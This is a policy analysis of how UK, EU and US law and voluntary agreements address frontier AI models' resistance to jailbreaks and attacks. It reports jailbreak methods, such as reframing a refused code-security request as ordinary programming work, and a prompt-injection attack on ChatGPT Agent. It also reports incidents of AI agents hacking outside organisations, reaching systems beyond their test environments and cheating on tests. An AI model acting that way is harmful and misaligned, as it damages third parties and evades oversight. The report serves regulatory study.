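The plan is also voluntary. The institute writes that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", and it could not do so on its own authority. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power even to make companies share their models, and relies on their goodwill. This gives it a reason to avoid proposals that developers would strongly resist.

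When DSIT published its response on the cyber security code, the British government also promised to place binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems. In November 2026, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still identified ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models and of independent verification of companies' safety claims. It lists first the need to define which harms the rules should cover and how much risk is acceptable.

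## What does European Union law require?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to test them against attackers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to inspect those models and fine developers that break the rules. But neither the Act nor the code of practice that most large developers have signed states what level of attack a model must withstand.

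### Which developers the law covers

The rules on attacks are in Article 55, which applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is a company that puts a model on the EU market. It can be based anywhere in the world under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

A systemic risk comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could do harm on a large scale, for example to public health or security. Since nobody can measure this directly, the Act uses training compute as a stand-in. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach that total in under two weeks:

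10²⁵ ÷ (10⁴ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities are comparable to those of models above it.

### What Article 55 requires

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties in the article. Providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep their models physically and digitally secure.

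The first duty includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" with methods that reflect the state of the art, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. The fourth duty is to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the equipment it runs on, which mainly concerns the theft of weights.

A developer that never attacked its own model would clearly break the first duty. One whose tests showed that its model was easy to jailbreak would have to reduce the risk, but the Act doesn't specify how many jailbreaks the developer must stop.

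### The code of practice, step by step

The code of practice is supposed to supply the missing detail. Outside experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Only one of its three chapters, Safety and Security, concerns Article 55.

A company that signs the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) starts by writing a safety framework, much like those that developers already publish voluntarily. The Code is more exact than most of those about what a framework must contain. The framework must define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards for each tier, and estimate when the company will reach the next one. The company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming the framework. Every update needs a changelog explaining what changed and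 why, which SaferAI found missing from some voluntary frameworks. At least once a year, the company must also check whether it has followed its own framework and record any breaches.

The company then works out what could go wrong with a particular model. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists adversarial testing, benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people among the accepted evaluation methods. The company uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, either as a number or as a verbal rating.

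Before release, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable under criteria it wrote itself. It must include a safety margin for possible errors in its assessment and for the chance that someone circumvents the safeguards. The company could set a minimum standard for resisting jailbreaks at this stage, but the code doesn't require one. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must either add safeguards and reassess the model, or restrict or withdraw it.

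Measure 5.1 requires appropriate safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Its examples of such pressure are jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains the model to stop refusing. The company must also take into account how it distributes the model, which matters most for open-weight models. The code's examples of safeguards include refusal training and opening access in stages, according to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm.

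Under the code, a company also sets a security goal, which names the attackers it intends to stop from stealing the weights. These must include its own staff and outsiders who do not work for a state, which is roughly the range of attackers in RAND's SL3. An appendix lists specific protections, such as keeping a register of the devices that have access to the weights. A company that leaves one out must achieve the same objective in another way. An assessor could check most of these protections one by one, so the code is much more specific about theft than about jailbreaks.

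**Outside evaluation.** Independent evaluators must test the model as well. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can skip this step if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption depends partly on comparing the two models' benchmark scores, which is risky because different benchmarks can rank the same models in opposite order.

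After release, the company must also give outside researchers free access to the model's most advanced versions, including some with few safeguards. It must not take legal action against those who test in good faith and disclose problems responsibly. Researchers who find jailbreaks have often worked without such protection, so these requirements could help them find weaknesses that the company's chosen evaluators miss.

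### What "sufficiently robust" leaves open

Two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a model's safeguards meet Measure 5.1 without misreading the code, because it doesn't specify which attacks count, how many attempts an attacker gets or how useful an answer has to be. For example, FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from Google, which has signed the code. One assessor could conclude that the safeguards weren't robust enough, because the same search found none for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Another could point out that the search found none for Gemini in biology, and that jailbreaks vary in severity.

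The measure is also somewhat circular, because safeguards are sufficient if they keep the risk acceptable, and the company decides what is acceptable. A company that tolerates more risk can therefore meet the same measure with weaker safeguards.

The company's freedom has limits. One of the code's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, says that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art". If two developers block a whole class of published attacks and a third doesn't, the AI Office could argue that the third has fallen behind that standard. FAR.AI's results would be useful evidence because its test compares developers on the same attacks. The third developer could reply that the recital says only "often", or that its model contains too little information about weapons for a jailbreak to matter.

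Signatories and the AI Office could settle some of this themselves. They meet in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs, and CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the July 2026 meeting covered the Safety and Security chapter. If they agreed on a test method, Measure 5.1 would be much easier to apply, even with its current wording.

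### Who signed the code, and what refusal changes

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. According to AI for Less Suffering, a website that reproduces parts of the Commission's list of signatories, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign.

| Position | Developers | How they show that they comply with Article 55 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others | By following the code |
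| Signed only Safety and Security | xAI (now SpaceXAI) | By following that chapter |
| Refused | Meta | By other means that the Commission considers adequate |

Meta still has to obey the Act. Article 55(2) requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. In practice, Meta has to explain its approach from the beginning, while a signatory can organise its evidence under the code's headings.

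Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to CSET. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But the European Commission's text states at the outset that following the code is "not conclusive evidence" of compliance. Only a harmonised standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, so the AI Office could still find a signatory's safeguards inadequate.

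xAI's partial signature matters more for jailbreaks than it might seem. The company rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright but accepted the one containing Measure 5.1, and its Grok 4.5 had the weakest defences of the four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

### Does the code ask too much or too little?

When Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The code's rule on outside evaluation is probably the best support for his second complaint. The code generally requires both internal and external testing, while Article 55 of the Act requires adversarial testing without saying that an outsider must do it, and a recital mentions internal and external testing as alternatives.

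One answer is that a developer that dislikes this requirement can refuse to sign the code and show that its internal testing is good enough. Another is that much of the code describes what companies already do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with documents from more than a dozen companies and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures.

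CSET, by contrast, considers the final chapter a minimum standard that goes "far beyond current industry practices", and welcomes it for that reason. Both findings can be true, because each measure can have a precedent somewhere even if no company follows all of them. SaferAI's grades for voluntary frameworks showed the same pattern.

The opposite complaint is that the code is too vague to change a careless company's behavior. A developer could complete every step, set a high limit on acceptable risk and release a model that is easy to jailbreak. Vagueness also makes fines harder to impose. The Commission has to show that a developer broke the Act intentionally or negligently, and the developer can more easily claim good faith if nobody told it how robust its safeguards had to be.

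The drafters avoided numbers for the same reason as the standards bodies, which is that numbers soon go out of date. The code's recitals also call for an interpretation that keeps it "future-proof". The risk of going out of date is a weaker argument against naming a test method, because the AI Office could update the method as attacks improve.

### How the Commission can enforce the rules

The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, so developers don't face 27 national regulators on these questions. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese report on the start of enforcement, matches the Commission's main powers to the Act's articles.

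| Article | What the Commission can do |
| --- | --- |
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Require corrective measures, including restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model |
| 101 | Fine the provider |

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A developer with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover.

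The Commission can also fine a provider for withholding information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. These duties to cooperate are much more definite than the duty to have robust safeguards. A company either hands over a test report by the deadline or it doesn't, so the first fines may well be for failing to cooperate.

Detailed rules on evaluations came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators demand the model's weights, source code and all the levels of access that the developer's own employees have. Evaluators could then test the model with and without its filters to find out which layer stopped an attack.

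The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Without those records, the developer can't train its next model to recognise the Commission's attacks.

Finding independent evaluators may be harder. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Red-teaming organisations such as FAR.AI often have such contracts. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission will have to balance skill against independence.

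Before the Commission can fine a company, it has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding to do this, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight.

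Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest attack success rate in Gray Swan's prompt injection contest, is one of these models. All four models on FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard are newer, so the duties already apply to them.

### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU and dealt with the requests directly.

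*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described the requests in two speeches in October. The requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office could learn a good deal about how companies deal with jailbreaks from their answers about monitoring. But one of the security questions was about a different problem, whether models run in environments that they can't break out of.

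The AI Office's most advanced cases concern that problem. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's model gained access to three organisations. Both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

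By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that these could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. A case about jailbreaks of a model already available to the public would avoid this dispute.

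On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall in connection with specific incidents.

The AI Office still depends heavily on what companies tell it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. The office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. It can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts.

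The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is a small team to supervise every frontier developer, but a basic jailbreak test doesn't need many people. FAR.AI's random search cost a few thousand dollars for each of the two weaker models, so the AI Office could repeat such a test cheaply. It would have more trouble deciding what result amounts to an infringement.

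### Article 15 and the unfinished standards

The Act's second rule about attacks, Article 15, covers "high-risk" AI systems, which are those for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and policing. A chatbot isn't high-risk just because it runs on a powerful model, so Article 15 does little about someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with a weapon.

Article 15 is a much better fit for the recruiter who uses AI to score job applications. It requires a high-risk system to resist outsiders who try to change its behavior or output, such as a candidate who hides instructions in a CV. The developer must take measures against manipulated training data and deceptive inputs "where appropriate". Like Article 55, Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate. The developer of a hiring system can also usually assess its own compliance before selling the system, without outside verification.

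These rules do not apply yet. They were due to cover high-risk systems from August 2026, but amendments to the Act postponed the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into products that EU law already regulates, Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

The delay happened in large part because technical standards were late. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's recognised standards bodies, to write harmonised standards for high-risk systems, including one on cybersecurity (draft prEN 18282) and one on accuracy and robustness. The original deadline was spring 2025. In October 2025, the two bodies shortened their approval process for the most delayed drafts and aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

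The Commission would still have to cite the finished standards before complying with them gave developers a presumption of compliance with the law. ETSI's baseline standard can't provide that presumption in the meantime because it isn't harmonised.

The Commission proposed to start the high-risk rules only when the standards and other support were ready. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, as the law firm A&O Shearman (2026) explains. If the cybersecurity standard is still unfinished in December 2027, developers will have to comply with Article 15 without it and decide how much resistance to attack is enough.

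The standards that the Commission has requested from CEN and CENELEC would not close the main gap in Article 55, even once finished, because they cover high-risk systems and not general-purpose models. A harmonised standard for general-purpose models could include a test method and a pass mark for resistance to jailbreaks. Until the Commission requests one and a standards body writes it, frontier developers will mostly rely on the code, which requires "sufficiently robust" safeguards.

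## What does United States law require?

No federal statute requires frontier developers to make their models resist attack. The laws that bind them are state laws, chiefly California's and New York's, and mostly govern what developers must publish and report. The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements and on its influence as a customer.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

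The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company of that size must do four things:

1. Publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights from theft. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
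2. Publish a report with each new frontier model. The report summarises the company's risk assessments and states how far outsiders took part in them.
3. Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell the authorities.
4. Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

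The first duty gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for the largest companies. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes, and the EU could fine the same company up to $600 million.

The state also receives less information than the EU does. A company may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, as long as it describes what it removed and keeps the full text for five years. The EU's AI Office automatically receives an unredacted framework from every company that signs the code of practice.

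SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have played one of a few roles, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. Cyberattacks count only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. Even a very damaging attack might therefore fall outside the definition if a criminal jailbreaks a chatbot for advice and then directs the attack personally.

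### How a developer with weak safeguards can comply

Alder, an imaginary company, promises in its framework that it will try fifty well-known jailbreaks on each new model and publish the results, and that its chief executive will then decide whether to release the model. Forty of the jailbreaks get a new model to help with chemical weapons, and Alder reports this accurately. The chief executive judges the risk acceptable because chemical weapons are hard to make even with instructions, and Alder releases the model.

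In its framework, Birch promises not to release a model until expert red-teamers have spent 200 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. After 150 hours, the team hasn't found one. Birch is behind schedule, so it releases the model and announces that it has followed its framework.

Birch's model is much harder to jailbreak, but Birch has broken the law because it departed from its framework and made a false statement about doing so. Alder has probably complied, since it kept its promises and told the truth.

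Alder's position still carries some legal risk. A framework must describe how the company applies safeguards to catastrophic risks, and the attorney general could argue that a few tests followed by an executive's decision do not meet this requirement. The framework must also explain how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. If developers came to treat FAR.AI's minimum as best practice, Alder would have to address it, but could probably do so by explaining why it chose a different approach.

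Publicity might influence Birch more than the penalty does. Customers can read that forty of fifty jailbreaks worked, and so can lawyers for anyone later injured with the model's help. But SB 53 also gives companies some reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one. A cautious legal department at Birch might therefore delete the 200-hour promise.

SB 53 meets two parts of the four-part test. It creates a legal duty and a sanction, but it sets no level of robustness and does not require anyone outside the company to check.

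### A jailbreak is not a reportable incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. The other two are actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A developer that learns of a universal jailbreak for its model doesn't have to tell California unless somebody uses the jailbreak and causes catastrophic harm. By then, a warning would be too late for other developers whose models have the same weakness.

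Some of the incidents that most worried lawmakers also do not fit neatly into SB 53's list of reportable incidents. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), state lawmakers cited reports of agents that had cheated on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, and called these reports a "warning shot". If a model broke into another company's network without injuring anyone, the incident would be reportable only if the model had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

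### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, which passed them in early 2026. No developer has had to comply with it yet.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
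| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| State body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

New York's legislature originally passed a tougher version in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. That rule was as vague as the EU's "sufficiently robust", but it would have let a court find Alder's safeguards too weak. The amendments removed it, so Alder could probably comply in New York as well.

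The main improvement of New York's RAISE Act over California's SB 53 is a new office within the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office will publish annual reports on large developers and can write detailed rules. It could, for example, ask every company to report its jailbreak tests in the same format, which would make them much easier to compare. The RAISE Act has the same strengths and gaps as SB 53 on the four-part test, except that the new office may eventually provide some outside verification.

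### Enforcement so far, and the attempts to override state law

No public penalty appears to have been imposed under SB 53 in its first eleven months, but at least one public accusation has been made. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level to stop the model itself from misbehaving, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

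OpenAI said it had complied. In its view, the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, which its tests had not shown. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. An attorney general who brought a case like this would have to prove what the company's document meant, and the company could rewrite an unclear passage before its next release.

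The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but in December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome, and states with those laws could lose some broadband funding.

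The order singled out a Colorado law on discrimination, but it also objected to laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. That objection could apply to SB 53. The law consists largely of disclosure requirements, so a company or the task force could argue that California is unlawfully forcing developers to speak. An executive order can't repeal a state law. A court or Congress would have to override it, and neither had done so for SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026.

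Some developers would prefer to build on the state laws. In June, OpenAI proposed that Congress write their main provisions into federal law, an idea it calls "reverse federalism" (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). SB 53 already lets developers report incidents under a federal scheme instead of California's if the state decides that the two are equivalent.

### Testing by CAISI

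CAISI, a centre within NIST, tests frontier models for risks to national security. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. By May 2026, all the major US labs had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release.

This kind of testing can find serious problems. In 2025, CAISI's testers discovered two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They combined the flaws with hidden instructions, as in prompt injection, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to control the systems the agent had access to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

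CAISI can also compare how robust models are. In September 2025 it published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. A regulator could set a maximum percentage for such a test, but CAISI has no power to do so.

The agreements provide outside verification, but they are voluntary and don't set a required level of resistance. A company that did badly in CAISI's tests could still release its model, although it might have to explain itself in California if its published framework had promised to fix whatever CAISI found.

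### The June orders and the unpublished August framework

According to Khan, Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" on 1 June 2026, the day before OpenAI published its proposal. An executive order instructs federal agencies. It can affect a private company only through powers the government already has, such as its control over what it buys and what can be exported. In the same month, the government used export controls to take a model offline over a jailbreak.

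By itself, then, the June order fails the four-part test, because it gives developers no robustness requirement that they could be penalised for missing.

In August the administration followed it with a framework for reviewing models' cyber capabilities, but it has not published the text. The framework can still influence companies that have seen it, but customers can't write it into contracts and independent testers can't repeat the review. Nobody outside the process can tell whether the framework contains a definite requirement, so the public evidence isn't enough for it to pass the first part of the test.

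A review of cyber capabilities also measures something different from a test of robustness. If two models were equally good at finding software flaws, but one could be jailbroken in minutes and the other withstood expert attempts for weeks, they would get the same result in a review of capability alone, although the first would be much more useful to a criminal.

According to press reports, the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a large exception because a check before release is the only one that could prevent misuse of an open model. If a reviewer finds a problem after release, a developer can add a filter to a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

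### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six company leaders signed a two-page agreement at the White House, the federal government's broadest with developers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, best known for the chips that AI models run on. No one signed for Microsoft or Amazon, which also develop models.

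The accord calls for four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
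4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord's most specific passage on security is a request that companies ensure their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". According to Mascellino, it follows a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached systems outside their test environments. The passage concerns models that misbehave without being asked to. At most, the first layer covers jailbreaks as one way a cyber, biological or chemical risk could arise, and the accord sets no standard for how well models should resist them.

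An auditor can check only whether a company's controls work as intended. At Alder, the auditor would confirm that the company had tried its fifty jailbreaks and counted correctly, and that the chief executive had seen the results. All of Alder's controls would be working even though forty of the fifty jailbreaks succeeded.

Companies appear to be free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the audit provision a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited. Her question is still fair, since even the payment-card scheme leaves such decisions to the card brands, not the merchants.

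The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and mentions no penalty for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is keeping to self-regulation for now.

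A signatory that never hired an auditor might still face legal trouble under other laws. If it told consumers that outsiders had checked its controls, the Federal Trade Commission could treat that as deception. California could seek a penalty if the company had copied the four layers into its California framework and then failed to follow them.

**It is unclear whether there will be an industry regulator.** The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees this as a path towards a self-regulation standard and welcomes much of it. But regular meetings do not amount to a regulator. Trump also spoke of a board to oversee AI safety but did not say who would be on it.

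*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes earlier talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a more substantial step, an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in a July essay. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine them or expel them from the business. FINRA's power depends on a federal law that makes most brokers join. Without such a law, an AI body could test only the companies that volunteered, and a company that disliked its results could leave.

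The accord therefore has the beginnings of outside verification, but it lacks a definite requirement for robustness, a legal duty and a sanction.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, will lead it. It will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids.

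Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust will also require the government and others to work with the industry. Intelligence agencies may know which groups are trying to misuse models and how, and testers could use this information to choose realistic attacks.

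The Force could recommend a robustness requirement, but a presidential announcement does not give it authority to impose one on developers. It currently meets none of the four parts of the test.

The Force's name uses "Super Intelligence", the government's new term for AI, which agencies also shorten to "SI" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The change does not affect what developers must do, but anyone looking for federal rules on AI now has to search for both the old and new terms.

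### What the government requires as a customer

Federal agencies spend heavily on software and could require a minimum level of jailbreak resistance in their contracts without waiting for Congress. The general terms they have adopted so far mainly cover other matters.

Since 2025, federal policy has told agencies to include terms on truthfulness and political neutrality in contracts for language models. If a supplier breaks these terms and does not fix the problem, and the agency ends the contract as a result, the supplier may have to pay for the system's removal. The government can therefore already penalise a supplier financially for how its model answers questions. But the terms target political bias, so a model that explains how to make a nerve agent could comply fully.

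Cloud services that hold federal data usually need authorisation through the FedRAMP programme. Independent assessors normally check each service against controls from NIST's security catalogue, SP 800-53, and agencies can refuse to use a service that fails. FedRAMP comes close to passing the four-part test on the security of the service and its data, but not on resistance to jailbreaks.

Federal law goes a little further for the armed forces. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to adopt a security policy for AI systems that covers threats including jailbreaks and prompt injection. It also calls for a security framework that the Pentagon can apply to its AI suppliers. The act binds the Pentagon directly, but a developer would have a duty only once the resulting terms appeared in its contract. Congress left the Pentagon to set any pass mark.

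The False Claims Act could apply to such a term. Under the Act, a contractor that knowingly lies about meeting an important requirement in order to get paid can owe the government three times its losses, plus penalties. An employee who knows about the lie can also bring the case and receive a share of the money. A contract that named a test and a maximum success rate, and let the government repeat the test, would pass all four parts. But it would bind only the companies that signed it, and perhaps only the version of the model sold to the government.

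One recent rule could make it harder to strengthen a model's safeguards. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, limits suppliers' freedom to change models that the government uses for national security. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, suppliers can change these models only with the government's knowledge and approval. An analysis that Fudan cites links this clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop certain limits on military uses of its models.

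The clause is understandable, since an army can't depend on a system that its supplier may switch off during an operation. But developers often respond to a new jailbreak by tightening a filter within days. If a stricter filter counts as a change to the model service, the developer would have to wait for approval before protecting its military users from an attack it already knew how to stop.

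## What happened when Washington took a model offline over a jailbreak?

No US law requires a frontier model to resist jailbreaks. But in June 2026, after researchers got past the safeguards on one of Anthropic's models, the Commerce Department restricted two of the company's models so tightly that Anthropic withdrew both worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days and prompted developers to draft a shared scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

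### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters and other safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use its models to defend important software. Fable 5's safeguards were therefore the main thing stopping ordinary customers from using it for expert-level hacking.

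Anthropic had expected attacks and, in the month before launch, doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of red teaming by the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms. None of these testers found a universal jailbreak for hacking, but Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks would exist.

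Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud business, found a jailbreak. When they asked Fable 5 directly to review code for security problems, it refused, but it cooperated when they presented the job as ordinary programming work. It identified several flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. Willison (2026) quotes her explanation that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Turning the model's output into working test scripts took several manual steps.

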